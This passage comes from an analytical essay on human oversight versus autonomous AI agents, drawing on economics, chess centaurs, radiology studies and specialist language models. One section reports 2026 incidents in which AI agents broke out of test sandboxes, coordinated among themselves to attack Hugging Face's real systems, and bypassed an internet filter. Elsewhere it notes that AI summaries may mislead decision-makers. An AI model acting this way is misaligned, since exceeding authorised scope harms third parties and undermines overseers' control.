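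At the machine's original speed, few companies would give up a person's judgement to finish the job 20 percent sooner. But with the fastest machine, the person takes up 96 percent of the time. Gwern concludes that companies may then replace people with a system even if it is worse in many respects other than speed.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed, and rivals without that delay will take the profit. But speed is also risky, and in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Gwern wasn't very surprised, since such a firm couldn't keep many people in the process and stay profitable, which made it hard for anyone to find the fault in time.

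Few jobs are as sensitive to delay as trading. Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but many organisations care more about how many jobs they finish in a week. A bank that reviews loan applications can hire ten reviewers, and if each needs 2 hours per decision, they can get through 40 applications in an eight-hour day. The bank has to pay the reviewers, but the human step needn't reduce the number of applications the machines can process.

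Dividing the reading among several people is much harder with the problems that motivate general integrators. Someone who has to combine chemistry, cost and safety into one decision needs to read the material on all three, so adding a second reader doesn't halve the work. If the two readers split the material, they lose information between them, just as specialists do, and the integrator was supposed to prevent that.

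A human step also matters less when another step is slower. If a drug trial takes four years, a committee that deliberates for a fortnight adds about 1 percent, so saving that time would be a poor reason to build a system to replace the committee. The arithmetic covers only time, so researchers have to measure separately, for each kind of work, whether the person's 2 hours make the answer better or worse.

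### The leader's menu

In section 27 of his report, Drexler argues that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. A person may be too slow to make tactical decisions, but he thinks leaders usually have time to make strategic ones. An AI system good enough to make an excellent decision is also good enough to offer several excellent options, with the likely benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, so leaders lose very little by making the choice themselves.

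In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo gives the counterexample of a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. He says there is no reason to keep her once she can no longer improve on either system's work.

The two men assume different things about her ability to judge the plans she is offered. Suppose there are three, which would earn the company $100 million, $98 million and $97 million. If she can't tell them apart and chooses at random, the company loses less than $2 million on average compared with always taking the best. If the third plan would earn only $40 million, choosing at random loses nearly $21 million. Drexler's argument therefore doesn't require a leader with much skill if every plan is excellent, but otherwise she must be able to spot the bad one.

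Ngo assumes that the advice already reflects everything she could contribute. That seems plausible for forecasts of sales or costs, but less so when the decision depends on what people want, such as how much profit the owners would give up to keep a factory open. The owners may not have decided until somebody shows them the choice. An AI system might learn to predict their answer, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide for them.

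A misleading menu of plans is a problem for both positions. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, who warns that a system's summary may leave out the one drawback people would care about, or present a plan as attractively as possible. Drexler also accepts that competition may favour AI systems that produce perversely appealing messages. A leader who can't judge the plans on their merits would struggle to notice either problem. She could ask a competing system to criticise the menu, which Drexler favours, but she would then have to judge the criticism.

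Drexler's case also depends on how long it takes to carry out a strategy. If a board spends 2 days choosing a plan that takes 90 days to execute, removing the board's decision shortens the whole process by about 2 percent. If AI systems cut the execution to 2 days, the board takes up half the time, and human delay starts to matter for strategy as it does for tactics. Construction, hiring and court cases will probably keep many strategies slow for a long time. A software company whose products AI systems write and sell has fewer of these delays, so the time its board takes matters more.

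Even if Drexler is right about leaders, someone or something still has to prepare the options they choose from, as with the minister's flood defences. For a whole company, that means combining finance, engineering, law and marketing. A general version of Karnofsky's tool AI could do this and leave the decision to the leader.

### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, bears on how much an economy would lose by keeping AI in an advisory role. It compares two deliberately extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never works independently. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any work that people do, including research, and can multiply. Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved its safety problems and that workers and companies adjust without disruption. He presents the two futures as limits on what might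 happen, not as predictions.

His model works like this:

- Output depends on physical capital and labour, and technology makes labour more productive. Tool World's labour force consists only of people. Agent World adds AI agents, each worth between 1 and 10 human workers.
- The number of agents equals the stock of computing hardware multiplied by the number of agents that each unit can run. The stock grows as society invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP in it, while the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year towards a floor. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise the number of agents that each unit of hardware can run.
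- Technology improves faster when there are more researchers, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. Agents do research themselves, and each is worth between 1 and 20 human researchers.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges. The economy grows by 1.8 percent a year without AI, by an average of 2.0 percent in Tool World, and by an average of 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045 Agent World's GDP is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, although in about 2 percent of runs Agent World's is slightly smaller.

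A few explosive runs pull that average up. Agent World's median growth rate is 4.6 percent, and if both worlds grew at their median rates for twenty years, its economy would end up about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. The difference is still a great deal of money, but the ratio is less than half the headline one.

The result is most sensitive to how many agents a unit of computing can run, followed by how much society invests in computing and how productive agents are at research. The first ranges over a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma calls it highly speculative. He also finds that growth hardly improves when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but that above 90 percent the growth advantage over Tool World exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045.

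Agent World grows faster than Tool World partly because of how Sytsma defines them. He says this is unsurprising, because he set up the model so that human population growth holds back Tool World. He also defines Tool World narrowly. Its AI raises output only by helping researchers, so a tool that lets an accountant complete twice as many tax returns adds nothing directly. Agents, by contrast, are perfect substitutes for human workers, so no step remains that only a person can do. In terms of Amdahl's law, Sytsma has set the 2 hours of reading and deciding to zero. He acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest people and machines complement each other, and that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if this continued.

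Tool World has narrow, specialised systems and Agent World has AGI, so the comparison changes generality and autonomy together. Sytsma doesn't model the case in between, where tools are very general but people still make the decisions, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the gain comes from removing human steps and how much from better integration.

He estimates that Tool World would need safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to match Agent World over the period, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. He considers that a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. But he also estimates that getting self-multiplying agents one year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median case. The first estimate might persuade a government to prefer Tool World, but not a company that hopes to collect part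 of the gain from getting agents earlier.

### Why people stay in the process

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Liability is one reason for caution, because a company is usually still answerable for what its system does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but a bank or hospital that faced the same rule would have good reason to pay someone to check its system's work.

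Liability isn't always a reason to keep the human step, however. If a system made fewer errors alone than with a person overruling it, an insurer might eventually charge more when a person is involved. Gwern suggests that aviation may be approaching this point, since human error now causes most airline accidents and it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer on balance.

Some laws require human oversight whatever it costs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

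Companies don't have to comply with this yet. Amendments have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, a supervisor who watches a stream of decisions and can halt it may be enough. Drexler distinguishes such monitoring from taking part in the work, and notes that in AI research people can do it from outside the fast loop. The law may therefore keep people in charge of a process without delaying every job.

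In 2026, California legislators considered a ban on firing workers on the decision of an AI system alone. How much work such a rule adds depends on what the human reviewer has to do, since an independent investigation takes hours and a signature takes seconds. Reviewers with too much work can end up signing without investigating. Gwern reports signs of this in the American military's drone programme, which struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its aircraft.

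The incidents of 2026 gave AI developers their own reasons for caution. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

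Gwern's claim that an agent is always at least as good as a tool assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and these agents had not. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

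In September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Taken literally, this moved those models some way back towards Karnofsky's tools, because it restricted their ability to act. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had further safeguards, and the pause was still in force in late September. The company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

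These pauses were expensive, but probably not enough by themselves to make companies prefer tools. If removing the person saves 2 hours on each job for the machine that does its analysis ten times faster, the agent has to complete 168 jobs, one after another, to make up for a two-week stop of 336 hours. At 0.8 hours a job, that would take less than six days. This calculation covers only the developer's lost time, not whatever the incident cost Hugging Face. If developers had to pay for such damage, they would have a stronger reason to keep a person in the process, at least for actions that reach other people's systems.

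## Chess and medical imaging: people who judge a specialist's output

Having a person review a tool's answers takes time and changes how many of them are right. Chess and medical imaging are good places to measure that change, because in both a strong specialist system advises a skilled person, and there is some way to check afterwards who was right.

### When overruling a tool helps

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A person checks its answers and overrules a share r of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one, so together they are right with probability

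a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

This is higher than a only if

w / r > a / (1 − a).

Suppose a tool is 90 percent accurate, and a doctor overrules 20 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 cases, the tool gets 900 right, and she wrongly overrules 180 of those. It gets 100 wrong, and she corrects 40. The team ends up with 760 right answers, so it is 76 percent accurate. The doctor has some skill at spotting mistakes, since she is twice as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but she would have to be more than nine times as likely for the team to beat the tool. Even if she caught every mistake, the team would be less accurate than the tool if she also overruled more than about 11 percent of its right answers.

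The required ratio rises steeply with the tool's accuracy, from 2.3 at 70 percent to 99 at 99 percent. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a tool that is more accurate than the person, where nobody changes an answer on which both agree. They prove that the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if more than half of the person's overrides correct a mistake.

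The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but they often aren't equally bad. A doctor who raises three false alarms for every extra tumour she finds lowers the team's accuracy, but her patients may still be better off. Improving accuracy is harder when a question has more than two possible answers, because the person can replace one wrong answer with another.

A tool's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its users will be. If the doctor would be 70 percent accurate by herself and the tool is 90 percent accurate, she will be only 76 percent accurate when she reviews its output.

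### Centaurs, 1998 to 2017

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a chess program, or engine. They drew the match 3–3. Players came to call a human working with an engine a centaur.

Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any mixture of people and engines. Amateurs skilled at using chess software won the first, ahead of grandmasters, and people still cite this as evidence that humans will remain useful. Later results were less encouraging. In the sixth tournament, in June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the stage before the finals, as Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

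In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan compared the quality of play over those years. He used a 2013 engine to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone. When he ranked the performances by how often the players chose the engine's preferred move, freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of the errors, freestyle players did slightly worse than the computers. The freestyle players' advantage was therefore already in doubt by 2008, because it depends on the measure used.

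The best head-to-head figures come from an online tournament for 30 invited entrants, which Nickel (2014) describes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines running alone, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They scored 56 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 40 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. However, they had White more often, in 54 of the games, and scored 65 percent with White but only about 44 percent with Black. With an even split of colours they would have scored about 54 percent, a result that could easily occur by chance over 96 games between equal sides. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware, the centaurs scored only 50 percent.

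Nickel concludes that centaurs gained mainly by exploiting advantages from the opening, since 20 of their 24 wins came with White. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* gives an example from the player who finished second. Before facing an engine that played automatically, Alcala used his knowledge that engines were predictable, which the engine itself lacked, to choose an opening move. He thought the move gave him more winning chances against a machine.

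People also compared the advice of several engines, a small case of integration, and sometimes did it badly. In one game, the player with Black consulted several engines, which rated two moves as roughly equal. He chose the one that led to a drawn ending. The other would have won through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. His opponent had noticed the engine Komodo analysing the winning move while he was thinking. Nickel blames too much faith in the engines, though the time limit must also have made the choice harder. In Nickel's later tests, one popular engine took 80 minutes to show the first sign that the position might not be a draw.

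In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, another participant, thought reports on the tournament had neglected human mistakes. He praised about 95 percent of the chess but said the rest had affected the results, as had people who missed their games. A human-engine team still won. At the 2017 Ultimate Challenge tournament, an engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur came third. One tournament can't settle a ranking, but the change fits the formula, because as engines made fewer mistakes, people had fewer to correct and just as many chances to spoil a good move.

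In centaur chess, where a human and an engine play as a team, a stronger engine with a well-prepared opening book was enough to replace the human, so nobody had to build a general system to do it. Chess makes this unusually easy because the whole position is on the board and both players can see it, whereas a doctor often knows things about the patient that the imaging tool has never received.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

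In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested what happens when radiologists get help from AI. They recruited 227 professionals, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. The AI was a 2019 algorithm trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

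Each radiologist read cases under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus the AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history.

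The AI alone agreed with the panel more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did, so Hinton was nearly right on that narrow test. Yet radiologists who saw its predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't, even though their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's. They also took 4 percent longer. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement, because cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

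The average includes gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds before)

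An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists had d close to 1 but b below 1, so they gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated that prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical case shows how these two errors can push in opposite directions. Suppose 10 percent of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, decides it is probably harmless, and puts the chance of the condition at 10 percent. The AI puts it at 50 percent, which is nine times the base rate in odds. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she should move to 50 percent. If she gives it half the weight it deserves (b = 0.5), she moves to 25 percent. But if the AI's figure was based only on the shadow she had already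 considered, she should have stayed near 10 percent. She can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still move too far toward its figure on a particular patient.

The experiment used an old algorithm, and the radiologists had little time to get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists in their daily work as a hospital system introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rates didn't change.

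The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the tool was, or that they had stopped checking it so carefully. Agreement rates don't show which is true, because the formula needs separate override rates for the tool's right and wrong answers. The steady death rate is reassuring, but most missed clots would not show up in it.

### Where teams gain

The radiologists' failure to benefit is fairly typical. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

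Some reports have overstated this finding. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI usually beat unaided people, but Martech Zone, a marketing site, wrote that combining the two produces worse results than either alone. The study's comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it sets them against whichever had the higher average, the people or the AI. When both averages are noisy, the higher one is probably somewhat inflated by chance. Still, this is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between a tool alone and a doctor using it.

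Teams tended to lose when making decisions but showed more promise when creating something, according to MIT Sloan (2024). One possible reason is that a person can keep the good parts of a draft report and rewrite the rest, but can only accept or reject a yes-or-no diagnosis. Teams also did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI. The AI alone was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake reviews, and giving people the final say made the results worse, as Josh Clark notes in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024).

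Campagner and colleagues found much the same in seven sets of medical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the tool's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show the override condition applied to their counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Tool alone | Together | Override ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
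| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.7 | 7.6 |

Clinicians and the tool together did better than either alone only in the last three rows, where the clinicians were at least as good as the tool. In the knee study, the tool was about 4 points better than the radiologists, but with its help their final decisions improved by only about a quarter of that difference.

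Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that strong tools make people less willing to correct them. The knee data don't fit that explanation very well. Those radiologists overruled 66 percent of the tool's wrong answers, compared with 42 percent in the colorectal study, where the team succeeded. Their trouble was that they also overruled 20 percent of its right answers, compared with 5 percent in the colorectal study. It may matter that five of the seven studies used simulated tools, whose mistakes might be harder to recognise than a real tool's. Both studies that used a real tool ended in a gain.

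### Changing who reads what

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in a screening programme. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, gives the full results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

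The rates work out to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the news site ecancer presented it as a 12 percent reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

There is better evidence that screening caught a larger share of cancers with AI support (80.5 percent) than without it (73.8 percent). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, epocrates reports. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the same trial showed 44 percent less reading work for radiologists and 29 percent more cancers detected.

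The trial compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it. No group had AI read the mammograms alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists made the software's judgements better or worse. We also can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the image. Still, shifting radiologists' attention towards the riskier cases saved a great deal of work without any sign of harm, and a specialist system was enough to do it.

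### Recovering what gets lost

Better displays might help people overrule correct answers less often. Campagner and colleagues recommend showing how reliable the tool is on the case in question, or suggesting other diagnoses to consider. They warn that a persuasive explanation can also make people defer to a wrong answer. The radiologists in Agarwal's study already saw probabilities, and the middling ones did harm. Hiding the AI's uncertain predictions would be easy to try.

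Brief training seems less promising. Agarwal's participants weighed the algorithm's advice badly even though they had read about its performance, looked at 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test before they began. About 60 percent had also used AI tools in radiology before. Longer practice with feedback on each case might work better, since people could learn which of their overrides had been mistakes. The lung study shows that habits changed over two years, but not whether they improved.

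Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists avoids the problem of weighing advice. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which patients should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, taking into account the cost of the radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone. The rule for assigning patients uses only the AI's prediction for each one. If the radiologists had combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, it would have been best to send many more patients to a radiologist with AI help.

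Software can also do the combining. In a small example, Agarwal and colleagues used a simple statistical formula to combine the AI's predictions with estimates that radiologists had made without seeing them. The combination scored 0.88 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the AI alone scored 0.85. To fit the formula, a hospital would need cases with known answers. It would also still have to pay for the radiologist's reading, and persuade doctors to submit their estimates and let a formula determine the final one.

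Part of the radiologists' contribution to that formula came from the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Access to it brought their estimates about 4 percent closer to the panel's. The AI had none of this information, because privacy rules make such records hard to collect for training. A model that used both the X-ray and the clinical history could take over some of this work. It would be broader than the 2019 algorithm but still a specialist system, since a developer could build it for chest X-rays alone.

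## Commercial language tasks: one general model, many specialised ones, or a team

Text was far easier to collect than the medical records the X-ray algorithm lacked. In commercial language work, general models took over many of the specialist systems' jobs within a few years.

### From one system per task to one model

In the mid-2010s, a company that wanted software to translate, summarise and answer questions needed three systems. The translator learned from sentences paired with human translations. The summariser learned from articles paired with summaries, or picked out the sentences that looked most important. The question answerer learned from passages in which people had marked the answers. Each system could do only its own task, and adding a fourth task meant collecting a fourth set of examples.

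Researchers then found that these tasks could share most of their training. Google's BERT (2018) first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. Developers could then fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on examples of one task, and a few thousand examples were often enough. Google's T5 (2019) treated every task as turning one text into another, so one network could translate or summarise depending on a short label in front of the input. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) only to predict the next word, but it produced rough summaries when a user typed "TL;DR:" after an article.

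In 2020, GPT-3 needed only a description of the task and a few examples in the request. It was still much worse than purpose-built systems at some jobs. OpenAI tested its translations with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. GPT-3 scored 32.6 from English into French, compared with 45.6 for the best purpose-built system, though from French into English it beat the best purpose-built system by 39.2 to 35.0. In 2021, Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation models" for systems like GPT-3, which developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks.

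General models later caught up in translation too. The 2024 findings of WMT, an annual translation contest, had the subtitle "The LLM [large language model] Era Is Here but MT [machine translation] Is Not Solved Yet". One of that year's strongest entries was Tower, an open general model that Unbabel had trained further on translation.

### Garfinkel's reasons and the GPT-3 test

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why AI systems might stay specialised. It is often easier to build two systems that each do one job well than one that does both. At the time, it was much easier to build a program that played one Atari game well than one that played them all well. Garfinkel thought this might reflect a wider principle, since cells specialise more in larger organisms, as do workers in complex economies.

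He later gave some reasons to expect the opposite, one of which was scarce data. Shakespeare left only 154 sonnets, so it helps to train a model on a lot of other English before training it to write Shakespearean sonnets. If there were a trillion of them, a developer would probably do best to train on nothing else. Translation systems for languages with few examples also benefit from training on other languages.

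Another reason was that buyers often don't know what tasks they will have next year. If finding, building or switching to a new specialist is slow, a system that can already do most things is worth having even if it does each of them a little worse. Coordination also takes time. Three people cooking a meal together have to decide who does what and track each other's progress, and sometimes one cook would have been quicker.

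Garfinkel noted that scarce data favours general training but not necessarily general products, since a developer can train a model broadly and then sell a narrow product. He also said that a supporter of Drexler's services would answer his other two points by arguing that AI systems might become very good at creating new specialists on demand and coordinating them. He wasn't sure whether this argument would hold in the long run.

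He gave his list in response to a proposal to settle the question by price. OpenAI had published GPT-3's results next to those of the best separate system for each task. The proposal was to compare the total cost of developing and using those separate systems with the cost of GPT-3. If GPT-3 was cheaper over a representative set of tasks, the market would probably favour general models. Convenience was also part of the comparison, because GPT-3's users could write requests in plain English instead of learning a different programming interface for each service.

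The comparison would have been hard to carry out fairly. GPT-3 performed much worse than the best separate systems on some tasks, so the two options weren't equivalent. Many of the separate systems were also fine-tuned versions of BERT, T5 or related models, and their developers had paid only for the fine-tuning. Whether these systems looked cheap would have depended on whether the cost of pretraining was counted. GPT-3 is now six years old and its prices are no guide to today's market, but anyone who repeats the comparison will still have to decide how to count pretraining costs.

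### Paying for the base once

By 2023 the shared first step had become an objection to Drexler's services model, at least as many readers understood it. They had pictured developers training a separate model for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest to automate, so that automation would spread gradually. The objection was that developers would not want to repeat an expensive training run for every task when most of what the model learned would be the same.

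Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Automating 100 tasks would cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task would still cost $1 trillion, but all 100 would cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies would then automate most of the tasks soon after the general model arrived.

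If only a few companies can afford to train a base model, most specialised AI products would depend on those companies, and a flaw in one base model could appear in thousands of products. Companies that release their models openly have reduced this dependence somewhat, because anyone can adapt such a model without paying for its original training.

Specialisation is still useful after the base model exists, because a large general model costs more to run than a small specialised one. A company that translates millions of documents may want a small model that does only that. For a job like running a company, where almost any knowledge might be useful, cutting the model down could cost more than it saves.

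### An illustration of the costs

The figures here are invented to show how building costs and running costs trade off. A generalist costs $100 million to build and 1 cent per call. Each specialist costs $1 million to build and 0.1 cents per call. With n tasks and q calls for each task over the systems' lifetime, the costs in dollars are:

generalist = 100,000,000 + 0.01 × n × q

specialists = n × (1,000,000 + 0.001 × q)

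The generalist is cheaper when n is greater than 100,000,000 / (1,000,000 − 0.009 × q).

| Calls per task | The generalist is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 101 tasks |
| 10 million | about 110 tasks |
| 50 million | about 182 tasks |
| 100 million | 1,000 tasks |
| More than about 111 million | never |

At low volumes, building accounts for almost all the cost, so the generalist pays for itself with slightly more than 100 tasks. Above about 111 million calls, the savings on calls cover the whole cost of building a specialist, however many other tasks there are. It is therefore cheaper to use the generalist for a long list of occasional tasks and specialists for the few that come up constantly.

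Fine-tuning adds a cheaper option for many buyers. Suppose a developer who has the generalist can turn it into a small specialist for $50,000, and that this specialist also runs at 0.1 cents a call. With 182 tasks and 50 million calls for each, the generalist alone would cost about $191 million, as would the separately built specialists. The generalist plus 182 tuned specialists would cost about $118 million. Tuning pays for itself on any task with more than about 5.6 million calls.

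These totals leave out the cost of combining results. Suppose a job involves three of the tasks. Three specialist calls cost 0.3 cents in total, and using a general model to read and combine the results adds 1 cent, for a total of 1.3 cents. If the general model did the job alone in three separate calls, it would cost 3 cents, more than twice as much. But if it could do the whole job in one call, it would cost only 1 cent, less than using the specialists and combining their results.

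### Where specialists lost and where they still win

Finance and medicine looked like good markets for specialised language models, because both have their own vocabulary and many customers willing to pay. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, did better on most of the tasks on which both had been tested. On multi-step questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 percent right and BloombergGPT about 43 percent. Smaller systems trained for a single job, such as picking out the names of people and companies, still beat GPT-4 at that job.

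Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 percent in May 2023 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In November, Microsoft researchers got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 by choosing better examples for each prompt and combining several answers to each question. They did not train the model further on medicine, but they used more computing on each question.

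Specialised models now also have to compete with cheap general ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared models on medical questions and recorded the cost of each request. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 86.8 percent right, 1.5 points below the best model, at a seventh of its price. A thousand correct answers cost $0.32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.29 from GPT-5.6 Luna, which was about one point more accurate. Most of the cheaper models were still well below human experts, so a hospital might have good reason to pay for the extra point of accuracy.

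Small tuned models do best on narrow steps that a company repeats very often. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that fills in a fixed form about each transcript. It matched much larger commercial models on this task and cost 46 to 76 percent less. At 10,000 transcripts a day, it saved $3,480 a month compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would pay for only a fraction of an engineer's time to maintain it. In a field that recorded "Pass" or "Fail", the model answered "Pass" for all 53 test cases. It was right 90.6 percent of the time, which implies that it missed all five failures. In another field, 20 artificial examples of difficult cases removed every error, so this problem may be easy to fix once someone notices it.

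*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tests models on relation extraction, which means finding statements in a text such as who works for whom. A tuned model with half a billion parameters scored 0.828 out of 1, close to the 0.844 of a model six times its size. It answered in about 22 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and users didn't have to send their documents to another company. According to its title, such models rival "zero-shot" frontier models, which are leading models given no examples of the task. That comparison is fair for a customer who would otherwise just type a request, but giving the frontier models a few examples might narrow the gap.

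*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls made to large models in three open agent frameworks, because most calls are for one routine action in a fixed format. The remaining calls presumably include many of those used to decide what to do next. If so, a cheaper system would have a general model coordinating small specialists that handle many of the calls.

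### The argument that AI should specialise

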